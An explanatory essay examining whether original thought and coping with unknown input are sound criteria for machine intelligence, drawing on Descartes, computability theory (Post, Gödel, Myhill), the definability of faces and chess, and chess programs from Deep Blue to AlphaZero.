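# Original thought and unknown input as criteria for machine intelligence

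## What does the argument say?

Original thought and the handling of unknown input are two proposed criteria for machine intelligence. The first requires a machine to come up with an idea that is new, has some value and is its own rather than its instructor's. The second requires it to cope with input that neither its designers nor anything it learned from prepared it for. People who hold these criteria often add that computers' best-known successes, such as beating every human at chess and picking faces out of crowds, are little evidence of intelligence. They argue that legal chess moves and human faces form sets that someone can define beforehand, and that working through a defined set takes no intelligence.

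The earliest clear version of the idea comes from the French philosopher René Descartes, in *Discourse on the method* (1637). Writers still apply it to the newest AI systems. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) draws on Descartes for the claim that a machine is a bundle of abilities, each fit only for situations that its creator could imagine.

Several computing terms recur in this debate. A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. Training automatically adjusts numbers inside a program, example by example, until its outputs are close to the desired ones. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training sets the strengths of the connections. A language model is a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text and produces text. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, with a scoring rule, that researchers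 use to compare systems.

### The argument in steps

1. Some tasks have inputs that a person can define completely beforehand. Chess is one such task, and recognising faces is another.
2. A machine that does such a task only applies the definition.
3. Intelligence shows in meeting input that lies outside any known definition, and in having thoughts that nobody supplied.
4. So success at chess or at recognising faces is no evidence of intelligence.

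Someone can accept all four steps and still believe that a chess program is intelligent, as long as the belief rests on something other than the chess. Step 3 has to mean that intelligence shows only in unfamiliar input and new thoughts, because if it also showed in some well-defined tasks, step 4 wouldn't follow.

Some history supports step 2. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) point out that feats of memory and arithmetic were once considered hallmarks of the human mind and are now trivial for a machine. They add that even chess is largely a matter of brute force search, in which a computer tries enormous numbers of continuations. That is a good reason to be unimpressed by a particular chess program, but it describes how that program plays, and a different player could approach the same well-defined game differently.

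### Either criterion without the other

The two criteria in step 3 usually travel together, although a system could meet one and fail the other.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus describes how a person recognises an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by comparing it to a typical Cézanne, without a checklist of traits that every Cézanne must have. A machine that did this would be handling unknown input, but it would not be having an original thought, because it would be applying an existing label to a new painting.

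The reverse case is a geometry program that Herbert Gelernter built in 1959. It worked only from a fixed set of axioms and a theorem to prove. One theorem was that an isosceles triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C. The usual school proof draws an extra line from A to the base. The program's proof instead compares the triangle with its own mirror image. AB equals AC, AC equals AB, and the angle at A is common to both, so the two triangles match and the angle at B equals the angle at C. Dreyfus found that Pappus had given this proof around 300 AD, although the cyberneticist W. R. Ashby had announced that the greatest mathematicians had missed it for 2,000 years.

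The proof was new to the program, but Pappus had already found it, so it was at best half an original thought. If he hadn't, this would be a clear example of original thought, because the program would have found an idea that no one had ever had in material that someone had completely defined.

Separating the two criteria matters because anyone who conflates them can dismiss any success on one by pointing to a failure on the other. They also have different origins. The demand for original thought is usually traced to Ada Lovelace's remark in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could originate nothing, while the demand about unknown input comes from Descartes.

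### Descartes's two tests

Part V of the *Discourse* is mostly physiology. Descartes explains the motion of the heart as the necessary result of how its parts are arranged, just as a clock's motion follows from its weights and wheels. He thought animals were entirely mechanical, so if someone built a machine with the organs and outward shape of an ape, nobody could tell it from a real ape. But he thought two tests would distinguish a machine in human shape from a real human.

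One test is of language. Descartes could imagine a machine that utters words, even words that fit what is happening to it, such as asking what you want when you touch it in one place and crying out that it is hurt when you touch it in another. But he could not imagine a machine that arranged its words in varied ways to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, which he thought even the dullest human being can do.

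The other test is of action. A machine might do many things as well as we do, or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it was not acting from knowledge. The test rests on a sort of counting argument. Reason is a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, whereas a bodily organ or machine part needs a particular arrangement for each action. Life presents so many different occasions that no machine could have enough parts, suitably arranged, to meet them all.

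Descartes also reached step 4, long before anyone built a chess computer. He noted that some animals outdo us at certain tasks but show no skill in many others. If excelling at one task proved that a creature had a mind, those animals would have more reason than any of us and would surpass us in everything. A clock tells the time better than we can, and it has no mind. Descartes went further than step 4 and took such uneven skill as evidence *against* reason.

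That last step works only if reason is a single all-purpose ability. *Defining intelligence* (1983), a short note from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, treats machine intelligence as a collection of separate mechanisms, of which the programs of the day had only a few. On that view, a machine that does some things well and others badly merely lacks some of the mechanisms. The note acknowledges that human abilities look more unified, since a single general factor accounts for almost all the variation in test results.

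Neither of Descartes's tests requires genius. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, report the philosopher Gerald Erion's reading of the action test as a test of common sense, which requires only what even the most simple-minded adult can do. The language test requires new sentences, which are much less demanding than new ideas. Descartes's argument therefore supports unknown input as a criterion, but its support for original thought is rather weak.

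Descartes concluded on the action test that a machine with enough different organs is "morally impossible". "Morally" here refers to a degree of certainty, not to ethics. In *Principles of Philosophy*, he calls something morally certain when it is sure enough for everyday purposes, even though it could conceivably be false. People who have never been to Rome are morally certain that it is a town in Italy, though everyone who told them so might have lied. Someone who deciphers a long coded message by shifting each letter, and gets good sense out of it, is morally certain of having cracked the code. Absolute certainty belongs to mathematical proof, where falsehood is wholly impossible. Robert Stoothoff's translation of the *Discourse*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, accordingly has "for all practical purposes impossible".

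The action test therefore rests on an assumption about how many parts a machine can have, which Descartes held confidently but did not claim to have proved. The machines he knew were clocks and moving figures. His argument would fail if someone built a machine with vastly more parts, or one that used the same parts for many different actions. The 2025 restatement in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* is open to a similar doubt. A creator's imagination limits a machine whose every response someone wrote by hand, but it is much less obviously a limit on a trained network, whose creators never specified the responses one at a time.

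The language test has held up less well as a prediction. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera observe that language models appear to do exactly what Descartes thought inconceivable. *Language and Thought* (2025) makes the stronger claim that language models are the only kind of AI system that reasons successfully across many domains in a way that goes beyond memorising.

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a more formal test, a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, archival evidence indicates that Turing knew of Descartes's test when he wrote. In one recent run of the game, described in Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, judges took the language model LLaMa-3.1-405B for the human 56% of the time. They took ELIZA, a simple chat program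 from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time, and the far more capable GPT-4o only 21%. ELIZA's higher score than GPT-4o suggests that the game measures skill at passing for a person, which is different from replying sensibly.

Descartes held that apt, flexible speech is a sure sign of reason and that no machine would ever have it. Machines now speak this way, so a follower of Descartes must either grant that some machines reason or stop treating such speech as a sure sign of reason. Many philosophers had already stopped treating it as one. In 1981, for example, Ned Block described an imaginary machine that talks just as people do but has no intelligence at all.

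### New situations in psychologists' definitions

Descartes was arguing about souls, but a milder form of his idea also appears in psychologists' definitions of intelligence, which were not written about machines. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 definitions, 35 of them from psychologists. Six of those 35 mention new or novel problems, situations or contexts. For example, W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as an organism's ability to solve new problems. Three of the 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups also mention new situations. Originality is rarer than novelty in the psychologists' definitions; a few list imagination, but only Stoddard asks for "the emergence of originals".

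Six of 35 is a minority, but Legg and Hutter argue that many of the other definitions imply the same thing, because emphasizing learning and adapting makes sense only if some situations can't be fully anticipated. None of the 18 definitions they collected from AI researchers uses the word "new" or "novel", though H. Nakashima's comes very close to step 3. Nakashima defines intelligence as processing information properly in a complex environment when nobody has set the criteria for "properly" beforehand.

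In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal by perceiving and thinking. They criticise Legg and Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, because it does not require the goals to be new. They count doing well at something familiar as achievement or expertise, and on that basis they judged that the AI systems of early 2024 had shown far more achievement and expertise than intelligence.

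Psychologists' definitions support the idea that intelligence shows in unfamiliar problems, but not the idea that it can't show in defined ones, so they support step 3 less than they seem to. Gignac and Szodorai want a task that the test-taker has never met, but they also want clear instructions, a standard procedure and answers that experts agree on in advance. Raven's matrices, a widely used test, fit this description. The test-taker sees a short series of shapes and picks, from a list, the one that best continues the pattern. The problem is new to the test-taker, even though the person who wrote it has completely defined it. Psychologists thus routinely measure intelligence with rule-bounded problems, whose possible inputs, permitted actions and goal are all fixed in advance, as in chess.

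### Do faces belong with chess?

The argument's weakest point may be that Step 1 puts faces in the same class as chess moves. Other skeptics about machines put them in opposite classes. Dreyfus contrasted chess, a "completely defined system", with the open-endedness of daily life. He took the recognition of varied and distorted patterns as a model of what digital computers could not do, and he named the human face as one of the most complex patterns of all. He treated reading a typed page differently, because a list of traits is enough to identify each letter.

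*Defining intelligence* also distinguishes the two kinds of task. It lists tree search (the branching look-ahead of a chess program) and pattern matching as separate mechanisms, and it says that pattern matching involves studying which classes of patterns occur in the world. Nobody needs to study the world to learn which chess moves are legal, because people made up those rules.

The argument then depends on what "definable" means. In the plainest sense, a set is definable if a finite rule, fixed in advance, determines what belongs to it (logicians have several stricter senses). The set of legal chess moves is definable in this sense because the rules of chess are written down. Nobody has written down a rule for recognising faces, and modern face recognisers use one that a program has fitted to examples and that perhaps no one can put into words.

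If a learned rule counts as a definition, then faces are definable, as step 1 requires, but so is anything else a machine learns to do, including conversation. A trained machine's success would show only that the task was definable, and no performance could count as evidence of intelligence. If only a rule that people can state counts as a definition, then faces have no known definition, and a machine that recognises a new one meets the requirement in step 3. A learned rule doesn't seem to determine what is correct, since a face recogniser can be wrong about a face, whereas the rules of chess determine which moves are legal. A defender of the argument might therefore deny that learned rules are definitions, but then faces would not be definable, as step 1 requires them to be.

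## What makes a set definable?

Whether a collection such as chess moves or faces is a definable set depends on what a definition has to let someone do. It might let them check whether any given item belongs, or it might only let them list the members without ever being sure what is absent. Logicians distinguished these abilities in the 1930s and 1940s, and the American mathematician Emil Post explained them in an unusually readable lecture. His *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* (1944) deals only with whole numbers, but the results carry over to text, chess positions and digital pictures because computers store them as numbers.

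### From finite lists to productive sets

The simplest definition is a finite list, such as the twelve months of the year. Anyone can check whether an item belongs by comparing it with each entry.

Nobody can write out all the even numbers, but a program can check whether any whole number is even by looking at its last digit. Logicians call a set decidable if some program always finishes and correctly answers whether any given item belongs to it. The set of legal chess moves is also decidable, because a program can check any proposed move in a given position against the rules.

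A set is enumerable if some program can list its members one after another, running forever if necessary, so that each member eventually appears. Every decidable set is enumerable, since a program can test each candidate in turn and write down the members. But some enumerable sets are not decidable, and the standard example is the set of programs that halt. We can list them by running the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, writing down each program when it halts. Every program that halts will eventually be listed. But a program that is still missing after a million years might appear the next day or never, so we can't use the list to confirm that a program runs forever.

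A second program that lists the set's complement, meaning everything outside it, would solve the problem, because one could run both programs side by side and wait for the item to appear in one of the lists. Post proves that a set is decidable exactly when both it and its complement are enumerable. He also reports Stephen Kleene's result that an infinite set is decidable exactly when a program can list its members in increasing order. To check whether 1,000 is in such a set, one runs the program until the list reaches or passes 1,000.

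Ordinary mathematics also contains enumerable sets for which no program can always determine whether something is a member. Some equations that use only whole numbers, addition and multiplication have whole-number solutions, and a program can list them by trying every combination of numbers in every equation. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given equation of this type has such a solution. Post wrote that the problem "begs for an unsolvability proof", and Yuri Matiyasevich completed one in 1970.

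Productive sets are harder still. A set is productive if, from any program that lists only members of it, one can compute a member that the program misses, so no program can list the whole set. The true sentences of arithmetic form a productive set. These are the true statements about whole numbers that use addition, multiplication and phrases like "for every number", such as the statement that there is no largest prime.

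### One case proved in full

The proof for one productive set is short and needs no mathematics beyond the idea of a program. We can number all possible programs by listing them from shortest to longest, and alphabetically within each length. W(e) is the set of whole numbers that program e eventually prints, ignoring any other output, and it may be empty.

A program that prints every whole number eventually prints its own number, but one that prints nothing never does. Let K be the set of all e that belong to W(e), that is, the numbers of all programs that eventually print their own number. (Post called this set U and used K for a closely related set.) K is enumerable, because one can run all the programs in the staggered way described above and write down e whenever program e prints e.

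Now take any program e that prints only numbers outside K.

1. Suppose that program e prints e. Then e is in K, because that is what being in K means.
2. But program e prints only numbers outside K, so e is also outside K. That is a contradiction, so program e never prints e.
3. A program that never prints its own number has a number outside K. So e is outside K, and program e misses it.

Every program that lists only non-members of K therefore misses at least one, the program's own number. The non-members of K thus form a productive set. K is not decidable, because a program that could decide K could also list all its non-members.

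The set of halting programs is undecidable for the same reason. For any number e, we can write a new program that runs program e and halts as soon as program e prints e. The new program halts exactly when e is in K, so anyone who could decide halting could decide K.

Adding the missed number to the list doesn't make the list complete. Suppose program 17 lists only non-members of K, and so misses 17. A new program can print 17 first and then do whatever program 17 does, but it has its own number, perhaps 5,204, and misses that. A single program could keep adding missed numbers forever, but it has a number as well, and misses that number too. Post concludes that any mechanical way of continuing this process leaves out a further number.

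The result for arithmetic follows from the one for K. The logician Kurt Gödel had shown how to translate statements about symbols and proofs into statements about numbers. His method gives, for each n, a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when n is outside K. Given any program that prints only true sentences of arithmetic, we can build a second program that runs the first and prints n whenever the sentence for n appears. The second program prints only numbers outside K, so it never prints its own number, e, which is also outside K. The sentence for e is therefore true, but the first program never prints it.

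This is a version of Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. A set of axioms with fixed rules of proof amounts to a program that prints theorems, so if all its theorems about arithmetic are true, it leaves some true sentence about arithmetic unproved.

### What Post concluded about mathematical thinking

Post called an enumerable set "creative" if its non-members are productive in this way. K is one example. In *Creative set*, Dushskii gives another, the set of formulas provable from Peano's axioms (the usual axioms for the whole numbers). He adds that all creative sets are the same set under different numberings.

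The name reflects Post's philosophical conclusion that mathematical thinking "is, and must remain, essentially creative", even for a fixed and well-defined body of mathematical propositions. Any system of rules for proving such propositions leaves out a truth. Someone can find that truth, add it to make a stronger system, and begin again. Post expected mathematicians to turn back at least partly from axioms to "meaning and truth".

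Post had held some form of this view for a long time. According to Stillwell's *Emil Post and His Anticipation of Gödel and Turing* (2004), he started around 1920 with the opposite aim, to find a mechanical method for settling every question in *Principia Mathematica*, the three-volume system from which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell hoped to derive all of mathematics. By 1921, ten years before Gödel published, Post had realised that no such method could exist, but he didn't publish his results in time.

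Post's conclusion supports the argument about machine intelligence less than it seems to, even though no rule laid down in advance is ever enough in this subject. Finding the missed number takes no creativity, since it is the program's own number and any computer can copy it out. The hard part is knowing that the program lists only non-members of K, and Post says plainly that there is no general method for telling. Someone who wrongly believes that it does may confidently name a number that is in K, which happens whenever the program prints its own number.

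The theorem does not separate people from machines. Post thought the evidence "overwhelming" that the formal notion of a computation covers everything a person could calculate by following a definite method, and he described such methods as apparently the only instruments people have. A mathematician who worked by fixed rules and made no mistakes would miss truths just as a program does, though the theorem does not settle whether mathematicians work that way.

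It also complicates the word "definition". The numbers outside K can be defined in one sentence, as the numbers of those programs that never print their own number. That definition was available in advance, and every number either fits it or doesn't, but it provides no general way to find out which.

### Myhill's three classes and beauty

The logician John Myhill tried to extend these distinctions beyond mathematics. In *Some Philosophical Implications of Mathematical Logic*, Myhill (1952) sorted ideas into three classes. Some properties are decidable, others are only listable (enumerable), and Myhill called those that are neither "prospective". The cosmologist John D. Barrow later made this classification known to a wider public.

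In *Teorias de Tudo*, the Portuguese edition of his *Theories of Everything*, Barrow illustrates the decidable and the listable with a page of text. Whether the page is grammatical Portuguese is decidable, because one can look up the words in a dictionary and check each construction. Whether it is meaningful is only listable, because a reader who starts with no Portuguese will find more of the page meaningful while learning the language. Barrow counts truth, beauty, ugliness, harmony, simplicity and poetry among the prospective properties, which show an "incessant novelty" that no finite set of rules can capture. Myhill concluded that "no non-poetic account of reality can be complete", a line that Wolkenhauer (2009) uses as an epigraph in *The Beauty of Mathematics*.

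Vaclav Edvard Beneš criticized Myhill's argument in *On some alleged philosophical implications of mathematical logic* (1953), and Myhill replied with *Retort to Mr. Benes* (1954). The doubt in Beneš's title seems fair. The proof that arithmetical truth is a prospective idea needs an exact account of which sentences are true, and a computation that turns any program for listing truths into a truth the program misses. Nobody has either of these for beauty. For any list of the marks of beauty, someone will plausibly find a beautiful thing that has none of them, but that is a guess based on the lists people have tried so far. Douglas Hofstadter's later use of productive sets to describe the letter A has the same gap.

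The prospective class doesn't quite capture novelty, either. Post constructed what he called simple sets, which are enumerable sets whose complements are infinite, but a program that lists only members of such a complement can list only finitely many. The complement is neither decidable nor listable, so it counts as prospective, yet there is no recipe for getting from any list of its members to a new one. If there were, one could start with an empty list, keep applying the recipe and end up with an infinite list. The picture of a rule that someone can always outdo fits productive sets, but not all prospective ones.

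Myhill pointed out that a problem can have a right answer in every case even if no method can solve it. Every number is either in K or outside it, even though no program can sort them all. Likewise, if beauty were undecidable, each poem might still be definitely beautiful or definitely not. People who complain that everyday words escape definition usually mean that some cases have no right answer, and undecidability is not evidence of that kind of vagueness.

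### A rule can exist without anyone having it

Logicians call a set decidable if a program *exists* that correctly answers whether any given item is in it, even if nobody knows which program that is. For example, in a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, the set of next week's winning combinations will have one member, so it is finite and therefore decidable. For each of the 13,983,816 possible combinations, one could write a short program that answers yes to that combination and no to all the others. One of those programs is right, but nobody can tell which before the draw.

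Post makes the same point in a footnote. He says that every finite set has a rule, but that whether anyone can discover its members from some description of the set is a separate question.

The number of possible digital pictures of a given size is also finite. A picture of 100 by 100 dots, each black or white, can take 2^10,000 forms. That number has more than 3,000 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Because it is finite, every set of such pictures is decidable, including the pictures that most people would call a cat and the pictures that would have made Napoleon laugh. The program is a table with yes or no beside each picture. Nobody could store the table, and filling it in would require already knowing which pictures show cats, so the guarantee that a rule exists doesn't help a person or machine that lacks the rule.

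Adding colour and finer detail only makes the table longer. The number of possible conversations of limited length is also finite, and Ned Block's imaginary machine, which talks as people do but has no intelligence, works from a stored collection of sensible ones. If "definable" means only that some rule exists, then every task with inputs of limited size is definable, and no real machine will ever meet undefinable input.

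A more useful question is whether a *short* rule exists. In *Theories of Everything*, Barrow (1991) describes science as a search for compressions, short statements that preserve the information in a long record of facts. Astronomers who know the law of gravitation, for example, don't need to store the position of every planet at every past moment. Sets of pictures vastly outnumber short programs, so almost every set has no exact rule much shorter than its full table. The set of cat pictures appears to be an exception, since a brain or a computer program that is tiny compared with the table can pick out cats fairly reliably. This could not have been inferred from the set's finiteness alone.

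### Learned rules and stated rules

"Definable" thus conflates three conditions: a rule exists, a person can state it, and a system can learn it from examples. Pictures of cats have a rule that a system can learn but a person cannot state. Training a neural network on labelled pictures produces a rule as a long file of numbers, with instructions for combining them. No person wrote that rule, and reading the file would not teach anyone what makes a picture a picture of a cat.

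The file does state the rule, since a clerk with enough paper and patience could carry out the arithmetic by hand and get the network's answers. Learned rules are therefore definite. But a person can give a machine a definition in advance only if they already have it, and nobody had this one before training. Even afterwards, the clerk wouldn't understand it.

A learned rule can be wrong about a cat, just as it can about a face. It exactly defines the set of pictures that the network accepts. If training has gone well, that set overlaps heavily with the pictures that people would call cats.

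People are in the same position with much of what they know. English speakers hear at once that "a big red balloon" is right and "a red big balloon" is odd. They learned this from examples as children, and most could not state the rule for ordering adjectives. Grammarians eventually wrote down a fair approximation, so whether a rule counts as stated depends on who is asked and when.

Stating a rule doesn't make it learnable. One sentence defines the numbers outside K, but no program can sort all numbers by that definition, so no amount of training will produce one that does. Even when a rule is easy, examples can mislead. Straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide its interior into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. Almost everyone then expects 32 regions for six points, but the answer is 31. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, so a learner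 always needs some preference among rules, such as for simple ones.

A person can also know a rule in full without knowing what it will produce. Stillwell describes a game with strings of 0s and 1s that Post was studying in 1921. Each step deletes the first three symbols of the string, then adds 00 to the end if the first symbol was 0, or 1101 if it was 1. Starting from 1010, the string becomes 01101, then 0100, then 000, and is soon empty. Every string Post tried either became empty like this or fell into a repeating cycle, but he couldn't work out whether all strings must do one or the other. More than 80 years later, as far as Stillwell knew, the question was still open.

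## If chess is fully defined, does playing it well take intelligence?

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, and a short program can list the legal moves in any position, usually about 30. Playing well means picking a good one, and the definition of a good move is much harder to apply than the rules for legal moves.

A definition of good play does exist, and it is short. A player in checkmate has lost, and a player who has no legal move but isn't in check has drawn. Otherwise, a position is won for the player to move if at least one legal move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every legal move leads to a position won for the opponent. All other positions are draws. A good move doesn't turn a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A program can label positions this way by starting from the checkmates and working backwards.

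Programs have worked out the best moves for the last stage of a chess game, but not for the whole game, which starts with 32 pieces. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes tables, worked out backwards from the end of the game, that give the best move in every position with up to six pieces and in some with seven.

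### The size of the full table

Tromp's *On the number of chess positions* (2022) gives the best estimate of how many positions a full table would need. Tromp and Peter Österlund drew a million random arrangements from a larger set that contains every legal position, and Österlund's program found that 56,011 of them could arise in a real game. Scaling that fraction up to the whole set gives about 4.79 × 10^44 legal positions, with a margin of error under 1%.

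Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, according to its designers' slides for Hot Chips, a conference on chip design. At that speed, examining every legal position once would take about 7.6 × 10^28 years. Even a million machines, each a million times faster, would need more than five million times the age of the universe.

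Most of these positions are strange, with extra queens or knights promoted from pawns. Gourion proved that without such promotions there are fewer than 4 × 10^37 possible arrangements of the pieces. Deep Blue would still have needed up to about 6 × 10^21 years to look at them all. A clever search can skip many positions, but nobody has found a way to skip nearly enough.

Good chess moves therefore differ from both cat pictures and the numbers outside K. People can state the rule that defines them, and a program that followed it would eventually finish. But the program would take far too long, so anyone who wants to play well, human or machine, has to choose moves in some other way.

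### Three ways to choose a move

Deep Blue combined fast search with a scoring formula that people had written. Before most moves, it

1. listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on, many moves deep;
2. scored the position at the end of each line, adding up points for things like the pieces left, the pawn structure and the safety of the king;
3. worked back to the present, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself;
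4. played the move with the best resulting score.

It saved time by abandoning a move as soon as it found a reply that made the move worse than one it had already examined. Scores of this kind are unreliable during an exchange of pieces, so such programs play out any pending captures before scoring a position.

Deep Blue's designers aimed to put every scoring term from chess books onto the chip. They also gave it a large store of known openings and endings. The machine itself searched for the best line from the current position, but the criteria it used to judge positions came mostly from people.

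AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with no such sense. Silver and colleagues gave it the rules, an input format shaped like the board, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on the length of a game. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a number v that predicts the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. To choose a move, the program explores possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the program hasn't yet explored much, and averages v over the positions it reaches. In matches, it plays the move it has explored most.

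AlphaZero learned by playing itself, starting with random moves. When a game ends, the rules determine its result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)², the squared error of its predicted result v, and to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. As the network improves, it guides the search better, and the search gives it better examples to learn from.

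After nine hours and 44 million games of training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion program that then scored positions using hand-written rules. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

No one programmed AlphaZero to value a queen above a pawn. During training it discovered the 12 most popular human openings. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in the network's internal activity, although the network had not been trained on human games.

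A program can even play well with almost no search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They trained a network to predict these estimates from the position and the move alone. To play, the program gets a prediction for each legal move and picks the move with the highest, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

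In fast games on the website Lichess, the program earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, and that people resign lost games while programs play on.

Memorization can't explain the results. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in its training. It was bad at finishing won games because it switched between plans when several moves all looked certain to win. Ruoss and colleagues therefore reintroduced a little search by using Stockfish when the network's top five moves all scored above 99%.

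This network developed its own way of evaluating positions, but it learned from evaluations that Stockfish produced by searching. Someone could argue that it merely stores the results of that search in a compact form. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's method, doesn't need another engine's evaluations, although its training does use search. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), one of its networks plays at grandmaster level without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that another Leela network correctly judged a position to be a fortress, a defence that the stronger side can't break down, and found the only move that draws.

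### Dreyfus's prediction

In 1965, few people would have expected any of this from existing chess programs. Dreyfus recounts that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960, the program Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

Dreyfus thought that chess programs were limited by more than slow computers. A good player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, helped by a vague awareness of the rest, and only then "counts out" the possible moves. Programs could only count out. Because the possibilities multiply so fast, a program has to discard some unexamined, and sometimes the winning line will be among them. "Thus, there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot", Dreyfus concluded. He added that for chess this was only a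 practical objection, because in principle a machine could calculate the whole game.

The practical objection didn't last. In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game to MacHack, a program from MIT. Thirty years later Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, and today no human player can compete with the best programs.

Dreyfus was right that programs discard some winning lines, but people overlook far more of them. His distinction between zeroing in and counting out was also a good one. AlphaZero's network does something very like zeroing in when it steers the search towards a few promising moves, and Silver and colleagues call this arguably more "human-like". AlphaZero ran on digital chips, although Dreyfus had expected such progress to require an entirely different sort of computer.

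### The perfect player

In an exchange on the website AskPhilosophers (Heck and Rapaport, 2014), a reader asked whether a computer that played from a full solution of chess would be intelligent. The reader suspected not, but found this strange because imperfect play might then show more intelligence than perfect play. Of the two philosophers who replied, Heck thought it clear that a computer simply programmed to make the best move each time would involve no "intelligence". Rapaport said that an agent that could play only chess would hardly be intelligent in any general sense. Rapaport also raised the question of how the program plays, but left it open because some people would say that only outward behavior counts.

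Skeptics can use this case to defend step 4 of the argument, that success at chess is no evidence of intelligence. The perfect player wins every game that anyone could win, and it only looks things up. They can argue that if perfect play needs no intelligence, weaker play surely doesn't either.

Heck's verdict seems right, but the skeptic's conclusion doesn't follow from it. A student with a stolen answer sheet can get full marks without knowing any chemistry, but when there is no answer sheet to steal, full marks are good evidence of knowing chemistry. The full chess table doesn't exist. Even with one silicon atom for each position, it would weigh about 2 × 10^19 kilograms, as much as a large asteroid. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained has 270 million adjustable numbers, and there are almost 2 × 10^36 legal positions for each of them. It can't be looking up its moves, so it must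 have some general way of judging positions that are new to it.

This also counts against step 2, which holds that a machine doing a well-defined task only applies the definition. The tables for six pieces do apply the definition of a good move. AlphaZero applies the definitions of a legal move and of checkmate, but for nearly the whole game it can't apply the definition of a good move, and nobody wrote down a substitute. Deep Blue is in between, since it used a substitute that people had written.

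Judging chess positions may well be too narrow an ability to count as intelligence, but that objection is different from the argument about the table.

### Is chess ill-structured in practice?

Simon doubted that chess, as people actually play it, is a well-structured problem. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), he counted a problem as well structured only if, among other things, it can be solved with a practicable amount of computation. Finding the exact value of a chess move takes more computation than that. Players therefore work towards rough goals, such as winning a pawn or exposing the enemy king, and change these goals as the game develops. Choosing a single move may be a well-structured problem, but over a whole game a player keeps redefining the problem.

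Even the full table would leave out part of what players mean by a good move. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If so, the table would label many early moves as draws, without distinguishing those that set the opponent difficult problems from those that make the draw easy.

Simon concluded that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and that AI would need no fundamentally new methods to cross it. Chess supports the first claim better than the second. A chess player has to invent goals during the game, much as an architect does when designing a house. But the pieces, the moves and the final aim never change, and a player never has to consider whether something outside the game, such as the weather, affects how a bishop moves. Success at chess is therefore evidence of finding useful goals within fixed rules, but only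 weak evidence of ability on problems where the possible inputs are also unknown.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

If AlphaZero has general ways of judging positions, people might be able to learn some of them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

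The researchers first looked for concepts in AlphaZero's network. They represented a concept as a pattern in the network's internal numbers that was consistently stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along worse lines it had considered, or consistently weaker if the chosen line avoided something. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero handle new positions of the same kind, and if it fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games.

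Each grandmaster then tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
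| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made the natural move of bringing a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero instead attacks with the bishop first, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. This takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king slightly exposed, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better game. If the pawn hadn't moved, the same sacrifice would lose.

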